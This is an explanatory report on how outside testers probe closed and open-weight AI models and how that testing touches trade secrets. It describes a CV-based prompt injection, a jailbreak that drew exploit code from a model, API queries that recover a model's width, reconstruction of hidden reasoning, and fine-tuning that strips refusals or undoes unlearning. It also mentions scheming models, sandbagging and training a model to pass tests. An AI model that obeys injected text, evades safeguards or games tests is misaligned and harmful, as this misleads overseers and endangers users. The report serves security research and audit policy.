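# Vulnerability testing of closed and open-weight AI models: access, trade secrets and repair

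## Closed models, open-weight models and their vulnerabilities

Vulnerability testing of an AI model is the search for flaws in the model or in the software around it, where a flaw is any property that permits harm or breaks a stated rule. Developers test their own models, but outsiders often find flaws the staff missed. Outsiders' access to a model and the response to their reports depend mostly on who holds it. Some developers keep their models closed, running them on machines they control and selling their use. These developers can repair a model for every customer at once, but they also decide how much outsiders can see. Others release open-weight models for anyone to download, which lets testers examine the whole model but leaves the developer unable to repair copies already downloaded.

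### Weights, fine-tuning and services

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. In a glossary, the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) define weights as the "learned numerical parameters of an AI model produced through training". Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model is good at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. To run the model, a computer uses the weights to do arithmetic on the input text and produces a probability for every possible next token. People do not write the weights by hand, and they cannot yet inspect them to predict what the model will do, except in limited cases.

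Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). The finished model is a set of files that are easy to copy, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model.

The usual way to alter it is fine-tuning: further training on a much smaller set of examples, at a small fraction of the original cost. A company might fine-tune a general model to draft legal documents or take medical notes. Developers use the same method to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. This is why refusals are fragile. A little extra training put them there, and a little more can take them away, sometimes without anyone intending it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, report that fine-tuning on ordinary, commonly used datasets can wear down a model's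 safeguards. (The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, so its account of the drawbacks of open release comes partly from a company that depends on it.)

Most people use a model through a service and never handle its weights. The service is either an application, such as a chatbot, or an API (application programming interface), which lets users' own programs send text to the computers that run the model and get text back. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model, from the user's side, as a system with a hidden procedure that may process text before and after the model does and may involve several models.

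Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the US developer released in June 2026 and built on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous requests and answers. When a classifier blocks a cybersecurity request, the system passes it to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, and tells the user. Another service could make the same switch without telling the user, and a tester would then be studying the wrong model.

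A test of the service measures the whole system but may not show which part failed. Testing only the weights leaves out the filters that customers would encounter. Even a test of the whole system may be too narrow. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that risk arises from digital systems, hardware and a company's governance together, and that testing any of them in isolation can mislead.

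### The steps from closed to open

Developers release AI models to different degrees. Bengio and colleagues start with models that nobody outside the company can use, such as Google's Flamingo. Next come models available only through a particular application (the image generator Midjourney), models that other programs can call through an API (Anthropic's Claude 4), and models that customers can also fine-tune through the API (OpenAI's GPT-5). All of these are closed, because the public doesn't get the weights. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. A developer can also release the training data and code, with or without restrictions on their use.

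Companies and newspapers often call any downloadable model "open source", which claims too much. Weights are enough to run a model and to change it. Without the training data and training code, though, nobody can rebuild it from scratch, and a tester who finds a flaw may have no way to trace it to the examples that caused it. The G7 ministers propose four labels:

- Weights Available AI comes with its weights and the code to run them, under a licence that restricts use.
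- Open Weights AI offers the same components under an open-source licence.
- Open Source AI adds the training code and the training data, or a detailed description of any data that the developer cannot legally or technically share.
- Open Source AI with Open Data includes all the data.

Hardly any prominent model qualifies as open source. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) applied the scheme to its own sample and found 28 closed models and 40 downloadable ones. The 40 split evenly between Weights Available and Open Weights, with none qualifying as open source. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) lists OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, as a fully open model, but such models' share of downloads has fallen. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that models with disclosed training data accounted for over 79% of downloads in 2022 and under 40% in 2025.

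A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot recall them afterwards. Hosting sites can take down their copies, which stops many casual users but not anyone who has already saved the files. Some developers therefore release models in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai first had vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then offered wider access and an API, and published the full weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations.

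How much an irreversible release matters depends on what the model can do, and open-weight models are now not far behind closed ones. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cyberattack tasks. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. It looks larger in other tests. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites a joint US and UK evaluation in which another open-weight model, Kimi K3, did not run code of its choosing on a target in any of 41 tasks. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, averaged 20 successes.

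### Three kinds of vulnerability

People in this field use "vulnerability" for at least three things: a bug in the software that runs the model, a flaw in how the model behaves, and a dangerous ability that the safeguards fail to contain.

The familiar kind of vulnerability is a software bug. *CVE-2026-22778*, a February 2026 entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a bug in vLLM, a program that serves language models to users. When an attacker sends vLLM a broken image, it returns an error message containing an address in the server's memory. Operating systems place a program's memory at random addresses so that attackers cannot guess where anything is, but the leaked address reduces the number of guesses needed from about four billion to about eight. The attacker can then exploit another bug, in a decoder for JPEG 2000 images, to run code on the server.

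Version 0.14.1 of vLLM fixed the flaw. The fix did not involve the model weights, and it protects any model that vLLM serves. However, it still had to reach other products. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* lists three of the company's products as exposed, and Red Hat was still adding security advisories to the database entry at the end of June.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), gives an example of a flaw in behaviour. A recruiter's system uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model does so. This is prompt injection, and in this example it involves no crash or error in the code.

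Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older database problem in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers solved that problem with queries that keep commands and data apart, so the database engine never treats data as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV as one stream of tokens, and it only predicts the next one. Developers can train a model to give priority to instructions, or mark the CV as data, and these measures lower the odds of an attack working. Blocking known phrases helps less, because an attacker can always reword. David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixed the way SQL injection was. He recommends limiting the damage with ordinary code, so that a model reading a stranger's email has no more powers than the stranger.

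A dangerous capability is a different problem, because the model does what its user asks and does it well. For example, researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards, and it identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of the report and on June 12 ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both products off for everyone.

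It is doubtful that the researchers obtained anything dangerous. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially a request to read some code and fix its flaws. When the company later gave weaker models the same task, every one it tried could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic was testing its own product, but if the results are right, the researchers bypassed the safeguard without gaining any capability it was meant to block. Anthropic responded by adding a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

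Dangerous capabilities and flaws in behaviour can rarely be patched cleanly. A programmer fixing vLLM can identify the faulty lines, specify what they should do, and leave the rest of the program alone. A model's behaviour comes from all its weights together, so there is no faulty line to replace. Developers mostly train the model to resist attacks they already know. Bengio and colleagues call this a "cat and mouse" game because attackers keep finding new ones.

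A further difficulty with capabilities is that the dangerous ones are often also useful. Defenders want a model that finds vulnerabilities as much as attackers do. A filter has to infer the user's purpose from the request, so blocking more attackers also means blocking more honest users. Leaving hazardous material out of the training data works better. Bengio and colleagues put it at ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities. But it has to be done before the model is trained, so it doesn't help with a model already in use.

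Filters also work only if someone runs them. A person who downloads an open-weight model can leave the filters off, and can fine-tune the model or edit its weights to remove its refusals. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models on that site in July 2026 whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards.

### The parties

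The developer trains the model and decides how to release it. An outside tester examines the model but is not employed by the developer. One example is CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared about three weeks after Z.ai published that model's weights. An auditor is an outside tester who checks a developer's claims and procedures against a stated standard.

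The host makes the model available, either by storing weights for people to download, as Hugging Face does, or by running the model on its own computers and selling access, as cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services do. A modifier changes the weights and often publishes the result. Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary users need no skill to get an unsafe model, because one capable team can strip the safeguards and upload a version that anyone can run. A modified model also usually inherits the flaws of the original.

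The deployer puts a model into its own product or operations, as the recruiter does with the CV scorer. The user types the requests. One organisation can hold several of these roles. Amazon, for example, was both a tester of Fable 5 and one of the companies hosting it. An attacker may hold none of them, like the candidate with the doctored CV, who never uses the recruiter's system.

The table compares closed and open-weight releases for the people who have to test and repair the models. In practice, access varies most for closed models, because the developer chooses how much to show. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, which draws on interviews with AI researchers, found that lack of access frequently limits research and that different kinds of research need very different amounts of access.

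| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can test it | Anyone with an account, within the terms of service; deeper tests need the developer's consent | Anyone with the weights and enough computing power |
| What testers can see | The system's answers, plus whatever else the developer chooses to show | The weights and every internal calculation, but usually not the training data |
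| Who can change the model | The developer; customers only through a fine-tuning service, if there is one | Anyone who has a copy |
| Whether a fix reaches every copy | Yes, once the developer and its cloud hosts update the service | No; each holder of a copy decides whether to install it |
| What the developer gives up | Little by default; some secrecy, including possible trade secrets, if it lets testers look deeper | The secrecy of the weights, sight of how people use them, and any chance of recalling them |

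## What developers keep secret and how testing can expose it

An outside test of a closed model shows some of the developer's secrets to people who don't work for the developer. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) say testers are unlikely to leak these secrets but describe several ways it could happen. The harm from a leak depends on what gets out. A developer whose weights leaked would lose control of the model for good, but OpenAI suffered no obvious harm when outsiders worked out the internal width of some of its models.

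| Asset | Testing that could expose it | How serious the loss would be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Tests that need the files themselves, or deep access on a poorly secured machine | Very serious and permanent |
| Architecture (the model's size and internal layout) | Tests that show detailed output scores or internal calculations | Slight for a single dimension, greater for a new design that rivals have not found |
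| Training data and methods | Reviews of documents, interviews with staff, and prompts that draw out memorised text | Serious: rivals could skip expensive experiments |
| Raw chains of thought | Tests in which the tester reads the model's unedited reasoning | Slight for a few examples, serious for thousands |
| Safeguard designs | Tests of filters whose workings the tester can see, and attempts to fine-tune refusals away | Serious for security until the developer changes the safeguard, less so commercially |
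| Unreleased models and plans | Any test before release | Serious until the launch, then slight |

Testers can question a model without getting its weights, and technical protections can allow even deep tests without releasing them. Safeguards are harder to keep secret, because the tester's job is to find out how they fail. Charnock and colleagues point out that someone who can fine-tune a model and study its classifiers learns ways around them. Some testers also get a "helpful-only" model, which answers without refusing. A dishonest tester, or someone who stole the tester's password, could use it to plan a cyberattack.

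### How API queries revealed a model's width

A user with only an API account can sometimes work out part of a model's architecture. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) did this to five OpenAI models, with the company's permission, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. The models are old and providers have since made the attack harder, but it shows how a minor feature can reveal a secret.

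Just before a language model chooses its next token, it reduces the text so far to a list of numbers called the hidden vector, whose length is the model's width. The model multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix with one row for every token in its vocabulary, which produces one score per token. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. Meta's early LLaMA models, for example, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192, so all 32,000 scores came from a few thousand numbers.

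In a toy model with a width of two and a vocabulary of four tokens, the matrix might turn the two hidden numbers, *a* and *b*, into the token scores *a*, *b*, *a* + *b* and 2*a* − *b*.

| Prompt | Hidden vector (invisible to the user) | Scores for the four tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| Second | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| Third | (5, 0) | 5, 0, 5, 10 |
| Fourth | (2, −1) | 2, −1, 1, 5 |

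A user who sees only the scores can notice that the third row is twice the second minus the first, and that the fourth is the second minus the first. Any further prompt will also give a combination of the first two rows. The four scores vary in only two independent ways out of a possible four, so the width is two.

The rank of a table of numbers is the number of independent rows in it. If Q holds the responses, one per column, W is the tall matrix and H holds the hidden vectors, then Q = WH, so the rank of Q cannot exceed the width *h*. The rank equals *h* once the attacker has sent enough varied prompts, provided that W has rank *h*, which it almost always does.

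Real scores contain rounding errors, which make every response look slightly independent of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore computed the singular values of Q, which measure how much the responses vary in each independent direction, and looked for a sudden drop. On Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model with a width of 2,048, the drop came after 2,047 values. The method was off by at most one on five of the six open-weight models they tried. On the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757, apparently because the model effectively uses only that many of its 768 dimensions.

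Commercial APIs did not show users all the scores. OpenAI's gave log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities that the model computes from the scores) for only the five most likely tokens, but its logit bias setting let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. The attackers added a large bias B to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside the original top token. Subtracting the original top token's log probability and B from a boosted token's log probability gives the difference between the two tokens' original scores. By repeating this across the vocabulary, the attackers could recover every token's score relative to that of the original top token.

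OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. The team could also recover the final matrix from the same responses, up to a change of coordinates. It did so for the two oldest models, but only estimated the cost for the other three to keep their weights secure.

| OpenAI model | Width | Queries to find the width | Cost of the width | Cost of the final matrix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
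| ada | 1,024 | Under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | Under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | Under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | Under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | Under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI asked the team not to publish the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models. This didn't protect the secret for long, because Finlayson and colleagues had independently found the same leak. In *Logits of API Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, they estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, using less than $1,000 of queries.

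A model's width roughly indicates its total size, but Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer they had stolen. They also doubt that the attack extends to the rest of the model. They explain in a web post with the same title as the paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), that the attack depends on the last step being a plain multiplication, so a single non-linear step defeats it.

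Google and OpenAI responded by limiting requests that combine logit bias with log probabilities. The attack is still possible without that combination, but it costs about ten times as much. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, and its models were not vulnerable. Carlini and colleagues also suggested adding noise to the scores, or padding the final matrix so that the model looks wider than it is.

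Such restrictions also affect honest testers. Charnock and colleagues note that log probabilities reduce random variation in test results. Finlayson and colleagues found that their technique could also detect when a provider had silently changed the model, which would help testers confirm that they are still testing the same one.

### Distillation and hidden reasoning

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs, without learning anything about its weights or architecture. Developers routinely use this technique, called distillation, to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the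 resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from Alibaba.

Raw chains of thought make especially good training material because they give the student model every step to imitate, not just the final answer. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained the small model Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It solved 0.76% of them before training, 3.43% after training on questions and answers, and between 52% and 55% after training on reasoning text from Gemini, Claude or GPT models. The results were almost the same for all three teacher models, so the student may mostly have learned to write out its working, which it could have learned from many sources.

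On the harder MATH problems, the same student gained much less from the reasoning, scoring 11% with answers alone and 12% to 16% with the reasoning. But the gain depends on the student model. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), a different small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored 10.4% on MATH after training on answers and 44.2% after training on full reasoning.

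Commercial developers usually show users only a short summary of a model's reasoning, which protects the reasoning only partially at best. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) summarised the readable reasoning of an open-weight model and trained a second model to reconstruct the full text from the question, summary and answer. They then gave this second model the summaries and answers of GPT-5.4 mini, whose reasoning is hidden, and trained student models on the reconstructions.

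One student, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 52.4% on a mathematics test after this training, compared with 16.4% after training on the summaries and answers alone. The open-weight model in that experiment was DeepSeek's R1, whose own reasoning ability probably accounts for some of the gain. But the method also worked with a much weaker model in R1's place. On a set of science and mathematics problems, another student scored 31.6% after training on the reconstructions and 19.7% after training on the weak model's own reasoning.

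A software flaw can also expose hidden reasoning. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Xint found a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses long conversations. The flaw let them move reasoning from one model to another.

Outside testers often want to read the raw reasoning because it can show whether a model failed at a task or underperformed on purpose. A test with a few thousand problems would give them about as many reasoning transcripts as the Shanghai team had answers. A developer that grants this access should therefore decide in advance where the testers will store the transcripts and when they will delete them. Carlini and colleagues deleted all the data from their attack after OpenAI confirmed the results.

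### The accusations of September 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through IP addresses and other technical records. Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with these companies and favours restricting chip exports to China.

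In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from US models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to the agencies, distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy, and the companies got around regional restrictions by using resellers known as "transfer stations".

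The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But two of the models they list, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, long after R1's release in January. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the period they give would still be wrong.

China rejected the accusations. According to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson called on the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears". In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral and common technique and said that some US companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. This is a fair defence of distillation in general, which the agencies themselves call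 legitimate, but it doesn't answer the charge that the companies evaded access restrictions and broke the terms of use. In talks in July, according to AsiaOne, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but they made no concrete commitments.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

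Developers' defences against distillation could interfere with outside testing. Anthropic looks for large numbers of repetitive prompts aimed at a narrow set of abilities, a pattern that systematic safety tests share. It has also tightened its checks on people applying through security research programmes, because distillers had used those programmes to set up fraudulent accounts. The US agencies advise developers to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. A tester mistaken for a distiller could unknowingly receive altered answers and publish wrong results. Testers should ask for written confirmation that the developer has exempted their accounts.

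### People who test several developers

Testers can also leak secrets from memory. A tester might see one company's filter stop an attack that gets past another company's filter. She may then recommend the better design to the second company without remembering where she learned of it. Charnock and colleagues mention this risk only briefly, as something that could happen by accident.

Known thefts have come through routes other than testing. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes one prosecution, of an insider at Google. The Justice Department indicted the former engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

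A testing organisation can assign separate teams to competing developers and show each tester only what the work requires. This is harder for a small organisation. Complete separation would also lose some of the testers' expertise, because someone who has seen several companies' safeguards is better at spotting a weak one.

### Trade-secret law

The main US federal statute on trade secrets is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, and the EU has a directive from the same year. Their definitions are similar. Information is a trade secret if it is not generally known or easy to obtain, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.

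A developer can show a trade secret to a tester under a confidentiality agreement without losing protection. The agreement counts as one of the reasonable steps the law requires to keep the information secret. Publication ends the protection, even if the tester had no right to publish. The developer can sue the tester for damages, but it cannot make the information secret again, and competitors who read the published information are generally free to use it.

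Both laws also allow people to discover a secret independently, including by studying a product they have lawfully obtained. A contract may forbid such study, though it is less settled how far a provider's standard terms of use can make it misappropriation of a trade secret. Careful researchers tend to avoid studying products whose terms forbid it. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026) examined how to make models reveal their hidden reasoning, but tested its attacks only on open-weight models because the major providers' terms restrict reverse engineering and automated extraction. The terms therefore kept honest researchers from testing the products where a leak would matter most.

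Trade-secret law does not fit distillation well. A developer sells its model's answers to any paying customer, so the answers are hardly secret. AsiaOne reports that distillation is not illegal but that OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms. Raw chains of thought have a better claim to protection because developers try to hide them.

Trade secret law makes exceptions for reporting wrongdoing. US law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. The EU directive excuses disclosures that reveal misconduct, if the person acted to protect the general public interest. But a model can have a dangerous flaw even when no one has broken a law, so a tester who wants to publish such flaws should get that right in the contract before the test begins.

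### What an open release gives up

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up any trade secret in them. It also reveals the architecture, which is needed to run the model, and the raw chains of thought, which anyone running the model can read. Outside testers can study all of this without a confidentiality agreement.

The developer can still keep secret its training data, training code, internal test results, unreleased models and any filters it runs around its own service. Most developers withhold some of this, as RedMonk's sample showed.

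A licence can put conditions on the use of published weights, but it protects them less than secrecy does. Licences usually rely on copyright, and it is unclear whether copyright covers weights, which are calculated by a computer rather than written by a person. Some researchers do consider a provider's terms when they choose a model whose outputs they will train on. *TraceForge* (2026), a study of how to produce reasoning data, trained the models that write and criticise the reasoning only on examples from Qwen3.8-Max, whose terms permit this. It also describes a variant for teams that see a legal risk in even handling answers from Claude or OpenAI's models.

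Other licences allow almost any use. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b in 2025 under Apache 2.0, which does not forbid training other models on its outputs. NSA, CISA and FBI nevertheless include gpt-oss-20b in their list of models that Moonshot distilled. Moonshot did not need fraudulent accounts or OpenAI's permission to use this model, whatever it did with the closed models on the list.

### When "proprietary" covers too much

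The definition of a trade secret is broad enough to include many facts about risk. For example, customers, regulators and competitors would all like to know if a filter misses one attack in ten. US courts have sometimes protected even knowledge of what does not work, so a developer could try to claim a failed safety test as a trade secret, even if the result is merely embarrassing.

The objection is weak against secrecy about weights or large collections of raw reasoning, which a rival could use immediately. It is stronger against secrecy about architecture. OpenAI had the widths of its GPT-3.5 models withheld, although the people who found them saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. Another team published an estimate anyway. Secrets also lose value with age. Carlini and colleagues published the widths of the three older models because OpenAI had retired them and disclosure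 could no longer do harm.

To judge whether information should stay secret, it helps to ask what a competitor could build with it. A filter's failure rate would help a competitor's sales staff more than its engineers, so the case for keeping it from the public is weak. The developer has good reason to protect the filter's design and the exact prompts that defeat it, at least until it has fixed the problem. A tester can usually report the failure rate without revealing either.

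Some of the information testers need is also valuable to rivals. For example, a tester needs to know whether the developer left hazardous material out of the training data, and how thoroughly, but rivals could use the filtering method. The developer can show the details to the tester in confidence and let the tester publish a judgement of whether the filtering was adequate, though they may still disagree about what to redact.

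## Choosing how much access a test needs

A tester and a developer can settle many arguments about access by starting with the question the test has to answer, then looking for the least access that could answer it. Before the test begins, they also agree on what they will conclude if the tester finds no flaw. They need this agreement because finding a flaw shows that it exists, however little access the tester had, while finding none shows only that the tester's methods, with that access, did not reach one.

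Suppose the recruiter who scores CVs with a model wants to know whether hidden text can change a score. An ordinary account is enough for this test, because the tester can submit CVs with hidden text and read the scores. An ordinary account isn't enough to determine whether a developer removed a model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens or only trained the model not to share it, because the answers may look the same in both cases.

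Testers can answer some questions without access to the model. Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models, published *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) about models that covertly work against their developers. The paper lists four claims a developer should be able to make: training did not encourage this behaviour, demanding tests do not bring it out, the model has never tried it while in use inside the company, and someone would notice the reasoning behind it. To check what the model did inside the company, a tester needs the company's logs and might never prompt the model. To check what training encouraged, she needs the training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

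### Model access, information and time

The usual terms for access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines a black-box tester as one who can send inputs and read outputs, and a white-box tester as one who can see and change everything inside the model. Grey-box access covers the many arrangements in between. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access, which is access to information beyond the model itself, such as its training data, its source code and the results of the developer's own tests.

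Charnock and colleagues sort access into model access, information and time. Their black-box access can include raw chains of thought, checkpoints, a helpful-only version and the option to switch off the filters, none of which an ordinary customer gets. Grey-box access adds log probabilities, control over how the model picks its next token, and fine-tuning on the tester's own data. It can also include some of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. White-box access provides all the activations, plus the gradients, which measure how a small change to each weight would alter the output. It also lets the tester choose what fine-tuning rewards and examine the filters separately from the model.

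Definitions of these access levels vary. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access. Apollo Research includes raw chains of thought in its requests for "white-box access", while Charnock and colleagues count them as black-box. A contract or test report should therefore list what the tester could do.

A developer can share information, in brief or in detail, about its training data, the deployed system's settings and tools, its own test results, and its safeguards. For test results, the least it can offer is a yes-or-no statement. OpenAI, for example, once told METR, a US organisation that tests AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. At the other extreme, a developer can hand over full reports and transcripts, which let the tester check whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test.

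More access of one kind only partly makes up for less of another. A tester with little time can use log probabilities to learn more from fewer trials. But a tester with only a week can't read a thousand pages of documents. Even the complete training data may not help a tester find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, if she can see only the model's outputs.

### Access levels and the EU Code

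The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety and security chapter Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and colleagues drafted, calls for outside testers to get "appropriate" access but doesn't precisely define it. The Code names three standards a company might use: "best practice", "the state of the art", and "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level (AL) for each.

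| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model access | Outputs, raw chains of thought, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, filters on or off | Also fine-tuning on testers' data, sampling settings, log probabilities and filter responses | Also all activations and gradients, fine-tuning with a custom objective, and the filters themselves |
| Training data | Topics left out, and topics with both harmless and harmful uses left in | As AL1 | Detailed contents and filtering methods |
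| System settings | System prompt, tools and permissions | Also tool connections and sampling settings | Also the design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
| Developer's own tests | Statements about the results | Also detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | A list of them, plus filter designs and performance | As AL1 | Also filter thresholds and safety training data |
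| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Proposed use | Minor updates and new models that pose little risk | Models with significant gains in ability | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the test result |
| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |

Charnock and colleagues' mapping to the Code is their own interpretation, and parts of it rest on inference. The Code requires companies to give outside testers raw chains of thought and the least-restricted versions of a model when they monitor it after release. The researchers infer that testers should get the same access before release, since the cost and security risk are about the same. They place fine-tuning and log probabilities in AL2 because companies had already offered each to someone. They place full white-box access in AL3 because,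 as of January 2026, no outside tester had tried it on a closed model. They warn that even "state of the art" access does not guarantee compliance with the Code.

The access levels are somewhat inconsistent. Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 as "minimal information", but it includes filter designs, which they class as substantial. They also say that AL1 leaves too little time to repeat tests or design new ones, although they assign it the same 20-day minimum as AL2. Companies can mix items from different levels, and the table is more useful as a list of options than as a grading scheme.

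A standard tied to current practice also changes as practice changes. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, analyse OpenAI's models from inside OpenAI. If one such arrangement is enough to set the state of the art, part of AL3 already belongs in AL2.

### The case for deeper access

Casper and colleagues made the first full case against relying on outputs alone. A tester can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible prompts that are 20 tokens long. The tester therefore has to guess which prompts matter, and her guesses shape what she finds. A developer who knows what the tests look like can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

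Companies have argued the opposite. Casper and colleagues quote Google telling the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as auditing inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Google may be right about source code, which reveals little about what a language model has learned, but its argument doesn't cover weights and activations.

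The best experimental evidence comes from Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight "unlearning" methods to try to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, forget hazardous biology. They saved each method's model at eight points in training and added one model published by another team, for a total of 65. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that tampered with the model's weights or activations.

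The table gives scores for the original model and four of the methods on a multiple-choice biology test, where guessing would earn about 25%.

| Model | Before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
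| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The problem is clearest with Representation Rerouting, where the best attack available to a tester who saw only outputs raised the score by two points, while tampering raised it by 40. That tester would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. For six of the eight methods, a single small step of fine-tuning restored more than 25 points. That is far too little training to teach a model biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the model. Only Tamper Attack Resistance resisted tampering well, and it left the model barely able to write fluent text.

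Fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. AISI then supplied a prompt attack that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. Fine-tuning therefore gives a more cautious estimate of the worst that prompt attacks could do, though not a guaranteed maximum.

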